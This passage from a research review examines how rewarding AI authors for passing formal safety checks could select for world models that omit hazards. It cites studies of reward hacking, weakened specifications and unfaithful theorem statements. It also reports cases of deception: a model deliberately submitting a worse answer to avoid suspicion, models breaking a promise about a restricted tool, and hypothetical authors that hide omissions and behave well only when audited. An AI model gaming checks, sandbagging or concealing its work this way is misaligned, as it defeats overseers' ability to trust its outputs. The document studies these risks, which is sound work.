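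The theorem shows that a harmful change exists, but training may never find it. It also assumes that every stochastic policy is available. For finite sets of policies, non-trivial unhackable pairs of rewards always exist. A developer choosing among only five fixed model authors might therefore happen to find that the authors with higher pass rates were also more accurate.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that during training, the true reward commonly rises at first and then falls as the proxy keeps improving. The worked example from the previous section can reproduce this pattern if the author starts out incompetent. Suppose 80% of its first world models are broken (they contain errors that make every design fail), 19% are wide and 1% are narrow. As before, half of the designs are safe, wide models pass 15% of all designs, and narrow models pass 60%. A verdict is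 correct if it passes a safe design or fails an unsafe one. Wide models give correct verdicts 63% of the time, and broken and narrow models do so 50% of the time.

| Rounds of selection | Broken | Wide | Narrow | Pass rate | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 19% | 1% | 3% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 0% | 83% | 17% | 23% | 60.7% |
| 2 | 0% | 54% | 46% | 36% | 57.1% |
| 3 | 0% | 23% | 77% | 50% | 53.0% |
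| 4 | 0% | 7% | 93% | 57% | 50.9% |

At first, selecting for passes improves the models by removing broken ones. Later, it replaces wide models with narrow ones. A developer who tested the method for only one round would find that it worked. Whether the later rounds count as reward hacking depends on the definition. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses the term only when a policy optimized for the proxy does worse on the true reward than the base policy. If the untrained author is the base policy, this occurs only in the fourth round, although accuracy has been falling since the second.

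One remedy is to stop training early. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* derives a rule for when to stop from the angle between the proxy and true rewards, treated as vectors. If the developer knows that the angle is at most θ, training can continue as long as the proxy rises steeply enough that no true reward within that angle could be falling. The rule may stop training while the true reward could still improve. For world models, setting θ is the harder problem, because the angle depends on how much the omitted hazards matter, and a developer who knew that would already have a better reward to train on.

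### Poor methods in simulated laboratories

Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath studied a similar decline among scientists in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016). In their simulation, 100 laboratories test hypotheses, of which one in ten is true, and gain credit by publishing positive results. Each laboratory has a power *W*, which is its probability of detecting a true effect, and a level of effort *e*. Its rate of false positives is

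α = *W* / (1 + (1 − *W*)*e*)

More effort reduces false positives but means fewer studies. Occasionally, an old laboratory closes and a successful laboratory starts a new one, which inherits its methods with small random changes.

The laboratories in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation begin with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75, which gives a false positive rate of 5%. When they held power constant and let effort evolve, effort fell toward its minimum. At an effort of 1, their formula gives a false positive rate of 67%, and the share of positive findings that are false rises from 36% to 88%. No laboratory in the simulation cheats or even chooses its methods. Smaldino and McElreath also let laboratories replicate each other's findings, with a severe penalty for work that failed to replicate, but this only slowed the decline in effort.

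*The natural selection of good science* (2020) objects that the result depends on laboratories being unable to choose better hypotheses. In its version of the model, laboratories can also put effort into theory, which helps them choose hypotheses that are more likely to be true. Careful methods then spread, and false positives fall to a minimum even without replication.

The objection applies only partly to world models. A laboratory with better hypotheses gets more positive results honestly, just as a company that builds better water plants gets more honest passes. If the same AI system designed the controller and wrote the world model, selection could reward it for improving the design. But an author that receives a finished design can raise its pass rate only by changing the model. Even an author that does both jobs can either fix the sensor or leave it out of the model, and leaving it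 out usually takes less work.

### Three states of an author

The simulation shows that selection can favor models that leave hazards out even when no author intends it, but an AI author may still have something like intent. Three different states of the AI author could produce the same narrow model of the water plant.

A habitual author leaves out sensor drift because training made it more likely to write world models without it, and nothing in its processing connects the omission with passing the safety check. A pass-seeking author leaves drift out because it has learned that narrow world models pass, without considering whether the omission matters. A concealing author knows that drift could push chlorine over the limit, but omits it and hides the omission.

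Research on AI training has terms for part of this distinction. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) defines reward hacking as taking unintended actions that lead to high reward, and reward-seeking as reasoning about what would be rewarded and acting on it. Either can occur without the other. A game-playing agent that steered a boat in circles for points was hacking its reward with no concept of what a reward is. A model may also seek reward without hacking it, as when it considers cheating on a coding task but does the work properly because it decides that a grader would probably notice. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped. Like the habitual author, it can do so from a narrow habit, without reasoning about the reward process.

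An auditor might expect the following signs. They are predictions from the definitions, since no experiment has tested them on authors of world models.

| Author | World model | Stated reasons | Response to a request for a wider boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual | Omits drift whether or not it would change the verdict | Conventional or missing, with no reference to the verifier | Adds drift at a realistic rate even if the design then fails, but may omit it again next time |
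| Pass-seeking | Omits drift mainly where it would cause a fail, and keeps harmless detail | May refer to the verdict or to what the checker accepts | Adds drift along with an unsupported safeguard, unless it infers that reviewers now reward width |
| Concealing | Includes drift in name and cancels it somewhere obscure, as with the daily reset | Plausible engineering reasons that differ from the real one | Complies visibly and moves the omission elsewhere |

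The most informative test would use pairs of designs, one in which sensor drift adds 0.20% to the monthly risk and breaks the specification, and one in which it adds only 0.01% and doesn't. An author that omits drift purely out of habit should do so equally often for both. If it omits drift mostly where drift would break the specification, it may be responding to the verdict. This still wouldn't be conclusive, because selection can also produce habits that depend on the design. For example, an author might have learned to leave out drift whenever the plant uses cheap sensors, which drift most.

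A model's stated reasons are weaker evidence. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can act on its beliefs about a grader without writing them down, and that its written reasoning often doesn't match its final action. Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8's internal activations during training and found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

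*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark et al., 2026) recounts a case of concealment in a related setting, taken from Anthropic's documentation of its Claude Mythos model. The model had gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". It apparently hid what it had done to protect its score, so an AI author that conceals hazards need not have any larger plan.

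Training may favor AIs that simply seek to do well over schemers, which do well only to advance a hidden long-term goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that a schemer needs an extra step of reasoning, because it must keep checking whether performing well still helps its goal. If the answer is always yes during training, that step makes no difference and might disappear, leaving an AI that simply seeks to do well. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current systems routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as hardcoding test cases and downplaying issues. Downplaying an issue is close to what an author does when it omits a hazard, but that behavior alone is consistent with all three states.

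### Whether training produces pursuit of approval

A model that pursues its grader's approval and one that pursues the intended goal behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the automated grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the Python programming language, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies the same coding tasks and calculated

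gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader favors them and users don't) − (rate when users favor them and the grader doesn't)

A positive gap means the model favors the grader's preferences over the users'. The documents had to include users with the opposite preferences because a model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that users like it too. Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been less reliable. In one trial, GPT-5.5 recognized such a contrast as a test and submitted code in the style the users preferred.

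The researchers applied the method to successive checkpoints of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favor, averaged over 14 coding evaluations and three features of coding style, grew during training. The gaps between the other authorities (users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law) changed comparatively little.

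Another experiment replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could not complete its task without the tool. After reading documents saying that the grader rewards task completion and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, a late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% after reading the reverse. For an early checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%. The late checkpoint had broken its promise at close to the higher rate before it read any documents, so most of the difference between its two rates came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty.

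To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps correctly indicated which authority each version was trained to please. Another version, which Redwood Research had trained to hack its rewards, had a mean gap of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed far less in a reward-hacking version of Kimi K2.5, which matched Redwood's impression of how thoroughly each model had learned to hack its rewards.

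The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a failed attempt to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. This counts against Meinke's statement that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking, at least if the statement covers every model trained this way. The o3 run and Olmo's training differ in many ways, so the comparison can't show which difference explains the different results.

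Varied training may encourage models to reason about reward. *Physics of RL* presents a toy mathematical model in which each attempt at a task either does or does not involve such reasoning, and both routes can in principle reach perfect performance. On a single task, reasoning about reward comes to dominate if it starts out more successful or improves faster. Across many tasks, it gains a further advantage if it carries over from one to another better than task-specific habits do. In the simulations, even initially rare reasoning about reward came to dominate once training was varied enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, written by Teun van der Weij and colleagues with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, similarly predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking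 reward.

The breadth of a model author's training could affect whether it learns specific omissions or a general strategy of leaving out whatever makes a design fail. An author trained only on water plants could do well by habitually leaving out sensor drift. One trained on water plants, delivery drones and DNA synthesizers would need a separate habit for each, while the general strategy would work for all three.

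The toy model's assumptions limit how far this inference applies. *Physics of RL* lists several of them as unrealistic, including the assumption that skill gained without reasoning about reward doesn't help an AI that does reason about it. One commenter objected that the model ignores the resources each kind of improvement takes. If reasoning about reward only works on top of task-specific skill, improving that skill directly may be a better use of those resources. An AI author trying to pass the safety check does need such skill, because it has to work out which hazard would break each specification.

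Whether an author learns to leave hazards out also depends on its starting point. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* holds that the final likelihood of a pattern of thought depends on both how likely it was before selection and the selection itself. If this is right, developers could influence an author before rewarding any verdicts, for instance by fine-tuning it on world models with a wide scope that give a reason for each inclusion.

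### When intent matters

The same unsafe plant passes in all three cases, so the author's state of mind makes no difference to the people who drink the water. A reviewer can find the missing drift by comparing the model with the plant's maintenance records, without knowing the author's motives. A regulator who waited for proof of deception would also leave ordinary errors in place, and Smaldino and McElreath's simulation involved no deception.

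Intent matters when developers judge an author by a sample of its work. Suppose an author normally omits a relevant hazard from half of its world models, and auditors thoroughly examine 100 of them. If it does this out of habit, the auditors should find about 50 narrow models. If it instead recognizes 90 of the audits in advance and writes wide models for those, the auditors should find only about five narrow models, all among the other ten. They would then estimate a rate of 5%, even though half of the author's unaudited models are narrow.

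An author that deliberately seeks a pass can also adapt faster than one that omits hazards out of habit. When reviewers start rejecting models without sensor drift, the habitual author has to stumble on another omission that reviewers miss, and selection then needs several rounds to spread it. The pass-seeking author could infer from one rejection what reviewers look for. It might even use methods that training never rewarded. Meinke cites an incident in which models hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get a high score, although training had surely never rewarded that. A habit of omitting sensors would be unlikely to develop into an attack on the verifier.

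Penalties may also teach a pass-seeking author less than developers hope. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against misbehavior may change only a model's beliefs about what each setting rewards, not its underlying preferences. But a pass-seeking author responds readily to incentives, as the late o3 checkpoint did when it believed that honesty would be rewarded. If it expects reviewers to reward wide boundaries, it will probably supply them, even for kinds of plant that its training never covered. That protects the public only where the author expects a review, and a company that turned to AI because world models were too much work for people will probably use most of them without review.

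## Training experiments that reward acceptance by a checker

Several groups have trained language models to produce output that passes a formal checker and have examined what the models learned. The experiments differ in how much control the model had over what was checked. In some, the model wrote only a program or proof for a specification set by someone else. In others, it wrote the specification, and in one it wrote a whole world model.

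### Programs written for fixed specifications

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer states what a piece of code requires of its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs, and the verifier tries to prove the guarantee. In the MIT master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter language model, to write Dafny code. Each task had an English description, a formal specification and an empty method to fill in. The 618 training tasks and 265 validation tasks came from APPS, a collection of programming problems.

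Training used a variant of GRPO with eight attempts per task. An attempt earned 1 if its code compiled and verified, 0.1 if it compiled but did not verify, and 0 otherwise. Attempts that changed the specification or told the verifier to skip the proof also earned 0.

The mean reward on the validation tasks rose from 2.2% of the maximum to 58.1%, then fell to 53.9% while the reward on the training tasks kept rising. These figures can overstate the share of programs that verified, because programs that only compiled earned partial credit. At the best checkpoint, between 53.4% and 58.1% of the programs verified. The lower bound assumes that all the other programs compiled, so that a verified share *v* gives a mean of *v* + 0.1(1 − *v*) = 0.581. The upper bound assumes that none of the others compiled. Before training, possibly none of the programs verified.

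Tan then read what the model had written for five validation tasks, the only ones whose outputs the software had logged at each checkpoint. The programs that passed verification were mostly short, and they changed less and less as training went on. In a task called Cowbell Packing, the specification required only that the answer not be negative, and the model returned zero. In another, about the area of a farm, the specification contained a function that computed the answer, and the model called it. The check for tampering could not catch either program because neither changed the specification.

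Only the cowbell program resembles a world model with a missing hazard, because it passes verification even though it is wrong whenever the true answer isn't zero. The farm program returns the right answer, so it does no harm to a user, though it is disappointing for a researcher who wants to teach a model to program.

Five tasks are too few to show how much of the gain came from weak specifications, but Tan's next step gives a rough idea of how common poor specifications were. Claude Opus 4.5 graded all 2,334 Dafny tasks in a larger benchmark on difficulty, faithfulness to the English description and how much of the solution they gave away. Tan kept 1,149 of them, including only 196 of the 677 that came from APPS. Some of the rejected tasks may just have been too easy, and the grades came from a single language model, but a developer who trains on such tasks without filtering them is evidently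 rewarding a good deal besides programming skill.

Tan ran two more experiments on the filtered tasks. In the second, a larger model could try each task up to four times and saw the verifier's error messages between attempts.

| Run | Language model | Measure | Before training | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS tasks, one attempt | 7 billion parameters | Mean reward with partial credit | 2.2% | 58.1% | 53.9% |
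| Filtered tasks, one attempt | 7 billion parameters | Mean reward with partial credit | 0.3% | 24.7% | 9.7% |
| Filtered tasks, up to four attempts | 30 billion parameters | Share of tasks verified | 5.4% | 32.5% | 31.1% |

The thesis's abstract describes an improvement in the verified pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%, but the 9.7% is the final score of the middle run, which used a smaller model, allowed one attempt and gave partial credit. By then, that model may have no longer been able to produce any programs that verified, since a model whose programs all compiled but never verified would score 10%. The like-for-like gain, within the last run, is from 5.4% to 31.1%. Little of that gain came from learning to repair failed code, since 87 of the 90 successes in the validation logs came on the first attempt.

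Tan observes that filtering made the reward more faithful but also sparser, because GRPO needs groups with mixed results. If the reward is pass-or-fail and each attempt passes with probability *p*, a group of *K* attempts has mixed results with probability 1 − *p*ᴷ − (1 − *p*)ᴷ.

The same formula suggests how a rare omission could become common among world models. Suppose an unsafe water plant fails under every wide model, but 2% of the author's models leave out sensor drift and pass. About 15% of groups of eight then contain at least one pass, and every pass comes from a narrow model. A single pass among eight attempts scores about +2.6, and each failure scores about −0.4. The other 85% of groups have no effect on the author, so training on an unsafe design would reward only leaving out drift.

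In Tan's experiments, the model exploited gaps in specifications it had not written, so the experiments don't show that a model author would create such gaps. The nearest equivalent at the water plant is a controller that developers train against a fixed world model that omits sensor drift. That training would not discourage the controller from relying on a single cheap sensor, which could make the plant more dangerous than the one the world model's author had in mind.

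### Proofs with an editable context

A model can sometimes change what a problem means without changing its wording. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) trained a 560-billion-parameter language model to prove theorems in Lean. The original reward required the file to compile and the target theorem to match the one the model had been given. The model could edit everything else in the file, including the commands and helper definitions around the theorem.

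Around the 80th training step, the pass rate on the training problems jumped. The team found that the model was using this freedom to get invalid proofs accepted. They wrote a program that analyzes the structure of the whole file, added it to the reward and resumed training from step 80.

To compare the faulty reward with the repaired one, they had a model from each run attempt 1,024 training problems. The model from step 100 of the original run got 999 proofs (97.6% of problems) past the old checks, but only 286 (27.9% of problems) were valid. The model from step 96 of the repaired run got 702 (68.6%) past the old checks, and 499 (48.7%) were valid. Anyone who chose between the models by the old checks would have picked the one that produced fewer valid proofs.

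The comparison covers one model from each run, both from after the surge, so it can't show whether the loophole damaged the model's ability to prove theorems or only stopped it from improving. The repair was also incomplete when the team measured it. Of the repaired model's 702 proofs that passed the old checks, 203 were still invalid, although the new reward scheme no longer rewarded them.

The team noticed the problem because the pass rate jumped. They might have missed a slower rise, like the one in the worked example of selection on world models.

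Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, built protection against such changes into the reward from the start. A verifier breaks a specification down into proof obligations, the separate facts it has to establish. The researchers' software counts these obligations before the model begins and rewards the model for the share it proves. Because the total is fixed, the model can't raise its score by reducing the number of obligations. An audit also compares the specification in the submitted program with the original. A full proof of the original specification scores between 2 and 3, and a partial proof between 0 and 1. A program that verifies only because the model altered the specification scores lower than either, between −1 and 0.

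This reward also worked better for training. On held-out Dafny tasks, the share of programs that verified rose from 66.1% to 93.5%, compared with 71.0% for a pass-or-fail reward under otherwise identical settings. On SWE-Proof, a benchmark based on repairs to real Python projects, the share rose from 56.3% to 100%.

But both safeguards need an original, which in this case someone else had supplied. An author that must decide which hazards a water plant has starts with no such list to be checked against. A developer could have experts list the hazards for a sample of plants and reward the author for the share it covers. The author would still get no reward for including a hazard the experts had missed, and including it might make the author fail a check it would otherwise have passed.

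### Statements that the model writes itself

*FormaRL* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) trained language models to translate mathematical problems from English into Lean, which is closer to a model author's situation. Each translation states a theorem, with a placeholder for the proof. A translation earned a reward of 1 if Lean accepted its syntax and a second language model judged it equivalent to the English problem, and 0 otherwise. Training used only 859 problems and no reference translations. On ProofNet, a collection of undergraduate-level problems, the share of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct's translations that passed both checks rose from 4.0% to 26.2%.

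They also trained models with each check removed in turn. With only the syntax check, the model quickly learned to write simple statements unrelated to the problem. For a complex analysis exercise, it wrote a theorem with a relevant name whose entire content was "False". On ProofNet, all of this model's statements passed the syntax check, but none matched the problem. With only the language model as judge, the trained model copied English sentences from the problem into its answer. The judge approved 74.7% of these answers, but Lean accepted only 0.3%, and none passed both checks.

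The first of these results is close to what the theory predicts for model authors. The trained model controlled what its statement covered, and the statement ended up covering nothing. But a syntax check differs from a safety verdict because it doesn't test whether the statement is true. A reward for provable statements would have steered the model away from "False" and perhaps toward "True". What an author leaves out depends on what the checker rejects. A safety verifier rejects designs that break the specification under the world model, so a reward for passing would mainly encourage the author to omit the hazards that cause the violation. The world model could still include all the pumps, tanks and valves, which would make it much harder to recognize as defective than a one-word theorem.

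In *FormaRL*, the second language model was the only check against empty statements, so its error rate matters. Huang and colleagues tested several judges on deliberately wrong translations of ProofNet problems. DeepSeek-V3, which they used for most of the training, rejected 93.5% of them, and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rejected 79.7%. Repeated attempts raise the chance that a judge accepts a wrong translation. If a translator submits eight wrong translations and the judge's errors are independent, the smaller model has only a 16% chance (0.797⁸) of rejecting all eight. A developer who requests new world models until a reviewer approves one has the same problem.

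On a collection of advanced problems, with 16 attempts at each, the model trained with the weaker judge found a statement that Lean accepted for 79.8% of the problems, compared with 66.7% for the model trained with the stronger judge. But it passed both Lean's check and the judge's faithfulness check on 31.3% of the problems, compared with 33.6%. Among the problems with an accepted statement, the share judged faithful was 39% after training with the weaker judge and 50% after training with the stronger one. The weaker judge graded both models, so any bias should have favored the model trained with it.

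Huang and colleagues looked for signs that the trained model had learned to fool its judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and found none. In one test, people reviewed samples of statements with valid syntax. They accepted 38.8% of the trained model's statements, while the judge accepted 50.4%. For an older translation system that had not trained on this reward, people accepted 25.0% and the judge accepted 37.4%. The judge's acceptance rate was about 12 percentage points too high for both systems, but the gap should have been larger for the trained model if it had learned to exploit the judge's lenience.

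This is encouraging for the use of language models as reviewers, but the judge in these experiments always had the complete problem in English. If a description of the water plant never mentions sensor drift, a judge that compares the world model with the description will not notice that the model omits it.

Program specifications are closer to world models than mathematical statements are, because they describe how something behaves. In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) trained models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to write Dafny specifications for existing code. The models exploited a reward for verification by writing weak specifications, so the researchers added another reward to counter this. *SpecRL* also guards against this behavior, and Ma and colleagues cite two more studies in which models wrote both code and specifications, and weakened the specifications.

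*Re:Form* began selecting programs that passed a verifier before the reinforcement learning started. It used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the training examples because two computer scientists can need about 220 hours to write specifications for 50 entry-level programs. When a specification failed to verify, the software sent the verifier's error messages back to Claude for up to ten rounds of repair, and it kept only the programs that passed. The verifier accepts repairs that weaken a specification as well as repairs that correct it, and people only spot-checked the results.

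Reinforcement learning also had a good effect in Yan and colleagues' experiment, where it increased the share of specifications that both verified and were stronger than the reference. The evaluation counted these separately from specifications that merely verified. A model that writes its own specifications can evidently learn to write demanding ones when it is rewarded for their strength. The researchers could measure strength because they had a reference specification for each program.

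### World models accepted by testers

*Agent2World* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) trained an author of world models on accepted examples, and the author improved. The author, a developer agent, writes a world model from an English description, either as ordinary code or in PDDL, a language that describes actions by their preconditions and effects. Another agent first searches the web for details that the description leaves out. Two testers then examine the world model. One writes unit tests for the rules in the description, and the other tries to carry out tasks in the simulated world and looks for unreachable goals, missing preconditions and inconsistent changes. The testers choose new tests based on the errors they see, and the developer revises its work until the tests pass or it runs out of rounds.

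To create training data, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini work through 2,400 synthetic descriptions. They kept 1,526 records in which the final world model ran and satisfied the testers, then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on them. This is one round of rejection sampling, except that Llama learned from another model's accepted work rather than its own.

They tested the student on Text2World, a benchmark of 103 planning domains, each with a reference model. The F1 scores below combine precision (how much of what the author wrote is in the reference) with recall (how much of the reference the author wrote). Hu and colleagues calculate F1 only for world models that run, and the published averages appear to count the others as zero. The two columns on the right therefore divide each score by the share of models that run.

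| Component | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Before, per running model | After, per running model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World models that run | 27.7% | 44.6% | | |
| Predicates (the facts that can hold) | 27.5 | 41.4 | 99 | 93 |
| Parameters | 25.5 | 32.6 | 92 | 73 |
| Preconditions | 16.4 | 17.4 | 59 | 39 |
| Effects | 17.8 | 21.5 | 64 | 48 |
| Average of the four components | 21.8 | 28.2 | 79 | 63 |

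The average score rose by 6.4 points, or almost a third, but much of the gain came from more models running. The score for preconditions rose by only one point, although the share of models that ran rose by 17 percentage points. If the domains that already had a running model kept their old scores, the domains that gained one averaged only about 6 on preconditions. Those domains may well be harder, so the lower scores per running model don't prove that fine-tuning made the AI author less accurate.

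They don't prove that its boundaries became narrower either. A precondition limits when an action can happen. A world model allows more than the reference does if its author forgets a precondition, and less if its author invents one. F1 falls in both cases. The difference is crucial for safety because a world model can still be a sound over-approximation if it allows too much, but not if it allows too little.

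Another of the benchmarks, ByteSized32, gives more evidence about what the author includes. The author writes 32 text games, and a language model judges whether each contains the elements that its description requires. After fine-tuning, the score for critical actions rose from 67% to 97%, and the score for distractors, which aren't needed to win, rose from 9% to 19%. An author that kept only what its task needed would presumably drop the distractors first. On a third benchmark, which consists of simulated control tasks, the score for planning with the generated world models rose from 0.23 to 0.32, where 0 is random behavior and 1 is planning with the true environment.

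These results fit the theory because the testers look for faults in the world model, while a safety verifier looks for them only in the controller. If the description of the water plant mentions sensor drift and the world model lacks it, a good tester reports the fault, and the author has to add drift. The same omission can help the author pass a safety verifier. In the terms of the Price equation, narrowness and acceptance should covary negatively in *Agent2World*, so selection should favor wider models, at least for everything the testers know about.

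The testers have only the description and the web search results to work from. GPT-4.1-mini acted as both developer and tester when the training data was created, so it could easily have missed the same hazard in both roles. The contribution of the selection itself is also unclear, because Hu and colleagues compared the fine-tuned student with the same student before training. An 8-billion-parameter model might have gained from imitating GPT-4.1-mini even without any filtering.

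### The untested case of safety verdicts

No published experiment seems to have rewarded a world-model author for safety verdicts and measured how the boundaries of its models changed. The closest studies each lack a necessary part. The specification-writing models of Yan and colleagues could earn reward by leaving things out, but they described short programs, whose code shows all of their behavior. A water plant, by contrast, has hazards that may not appear in any document the author is given. The author in *Agent2World* wrote world models, but the testers rewarded it for fidelity.

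The most important missing number is the difference in pass rates between the narrow and wide models that real AI authors write. The theory's worked example uses assumed rates of 60% and 15%, but the real rates could be much closer, for instance if authors' omissions rarely involve a decisive hazard.

It is also unknown what kind of omission would spread. The exploits in these experiments were mostly crude, such as returning zero or stating "False". Crude omissions may not spread in a world model that engineers have to read, since even a hurried reviewer would notice that a plant had no pumps. Training might then stall, or it might produce omissions that look like ordinary engineering judgment, such as a one-day horizon or a sensor that starts each run newly calibrated. Tan's five logged tasks and the syntax check in *FormaRL* cannot show which is more likely, because no one reviewed those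 models' outputs before they were rewarded.

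## Audits of specifications and world models written by AI

Selection can spread narrow world models only if AI authors already write some narrow ones and some wide ones. In two studies from late 2026, researchers asked existing language models for accurate formal descriptions and looked for what they left out. The researchers did not train the models on verdicts, so the results show the variation that such training could act on.

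### Specifications for 500 software issues

*SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 500 real issues, such as bug reports, from 12 open-source Python projects. Given the text of each issue and the project's code, the model had to write a formal specification of the corrected behavior and a small implementation that a verifier accepted under that specification. The researchers told the model that the grade would depend on the quality of the specification, and instructed it to consider whether an incorrect implementation could still pass.

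Such a specification partly serves as a world model. The functions that need repair correspond to the controller at the water plant, and the functions that the repair calls but does not change correspond to the controller's surroundings. The author describes these surroundings with axioms, which the verifier accepts without proof.

Three language-model judges audited each specification for five properties. The judges could run trial implementations through the verifier and test the axioms against the real functions. A specification passed only if a majority accepted it on all five. The researchers repeated the exercise with three verifiers: Nagini (which checks Python), Velvet (which is built on Lean) and Lean. The percentages below are the shares of specifications that failed.

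| Property | Requirement | Nagini | Velvet | Lean | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound axioms | Every axiom is true of the real function, and none describes behavior that the repair introduces | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 1.9% |
| Admissibility | The preconditions exclude no input that the corrected code should handle | 5.0% | 3.6% | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| Soundness | Correct code satisfies the specification | 11.2% | 12.4% | 15.6% | 13.1% |
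| Completeness | No buggy version of the described functions satisfies the specification | 5.6% | 2.8% | 3.4% | 3.9% |
| Faithfulness | The described functions cover all the behavior that the issue requires | 52.2% | 38.0% | 37.2% | 42.5% |
| All five | | 54.0% | 40.0% | 38.6% | 44.2% |

Faithfulness is the property closest to the width of a model boundary, and it accounts for most of the failures. In four repeated runs with Nagini, 1,002 of 1,997 specifications failed the audit. Of those, 955 were unfaithful, including 559 that had no other problem. A specification that describes one function perfectly can still allow an author to get the next function wrong.

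An author who excludes inputs, such as muddy river water after a storm, fails on admissibility. One who idealizes the surroundings, for instance by assuming that a pump cannot stick open, fails on the axioms. In the table, neither property failed in more than 5% of cases, which counts against the idea that AI authors habitually shrink the input domain to make a proof easier. But the instructions explicitly asked for permissive preconditions and true axioms, and an author rewarded only for passing might behave differently.

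Authors can also err by allowing too many inputs. In *Beyond Postconditions*, Richter and Wehrheim (2025) report that models asked only for postconditions (statements about a function's output) typically ignore assumptions about its input. One function was meant to find the largest prime factor of a number greater than 1. With only a postcondition to check, the verifier reported a bug for the input 1. When the researchers also asked for preconditions, the models generally wrote ones that matched the developers' intentions, and false alarms became rarer.

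Such errors are on the cautious side, but they give authors who are rewarded for passing safety checks a reason to add preconditions. The reward would first encourage authors to add the legitimate preconditions, and it would then encourage them to add others that exclude real hazards.

### An omission that let a faulty repair pass

One of the 500 issues concerned Django, a framework for building websites. A date form crashed if a visitor entered a year with 16 digits. The correct fix makes the form's code return the text "0-0-0", which the form then rejects as an invalid date.

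Claude's specification required the code to either accept a date or use a fallback. It did not describe the text the fallback returns, so a repair that passed the enormous year back to the form would also satisfy it. All three judges rejected the specification on faithfulness and accepted it on the other four properties.

In a different run, Claude had to repair the project as well as write a specification, and it produced this same faulty repair. Its specification again left out the returned text, and the verifier accepted its implementation on the first attempt. Claude checked that the crash had stopped, saw the 16-digit year in the output and submitted its work, which failed the project's hidden tests.

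The boundary let a faulty repair pass, but Claude probably didn't choose it for that reason. Claude made the same faulty repair in both runs, even though the first run ignored repairs, so it had most likely misunderstood what the form should do.

### What the verdict and the audit say about the repair

Ma and colleagues also audited the specifications from runs in which Claude wrote both a specification and a repair. The judges did not see the repairs or their test results. Averaged over the three verifiers, 92.3% of the specifications from unresolved issues failed the audit, compared with 50.5% of those from resolved issues. For Nagini, the repair failed the hidden tests in 22.3% of the cases in which the specification failed the audit, and in 2.1% of those in which the specification passed.

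The verifier's verdict was much less informative. In one Nagini run, 498 of the 500 implementations passed verification, and 429 of those 498 (86.1%) came with a repair that passed the hidden tests. The share among all 500 was 86.2%, so verification did not help predict whether a repair worked. When the researchers supplied a correct specification instead, the average share of working repairs rose to about 95%.

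These figures don't prove that omissions cause bad repairs. A misunderstanding can spoil both the specification and the repair, as it did with the date form, and a difficult issue makes both harder to get right. Half of the specifications that accompanied working repairs also failed the audit, so omissions were often harmless, at least as far as the tests could detect.

Larger tasks seem to make the problem worse. The researchers repeated the exercise on 242 issues from SWE-bench Pro, where repairs change an average of nine functions instead of two. The judges accepted 31% to 49% of Claude's specifications, depending on the verifier. A world model of a water plant would have to cover even more, including the plant's machinery, staff and weather.

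### World models of games and everyday situations

In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) had five language models write complete world models from English descriptions. Each world model had to list the players, the possible states, each player's available actions, the probability of each next state and what each player observes. The 410 results covered simple games, open-ended situations involving scarce resources or safety trade-offs, and scenarios that depend on local culture.

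The researchers first checked mechanically that a world model ran and was consistent, for example that its probabilities added up to one. They then scored it against a reference for precision and for coverage, also called recall, which is the share of the reference that the author reproduced.

Suppose a reference for the water plant has ten elements, and an author writes six, five of which match. Coverage is then 5/10, or 0.50, and precision is 5/6, or 0.83. Low coverage suggests that the author left elements out, and low precision suggests that the author added some that aren't in the reference.

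In the games, 134 of 135 world models passed the mechanical checks, but only 28 matched the reference exactly. The AI authors mostly added structure. For a bidding game with two permitted bids, Claude Opus 5 wrote a world model with four bids and 101 states, although the task had ruled out invented bids.

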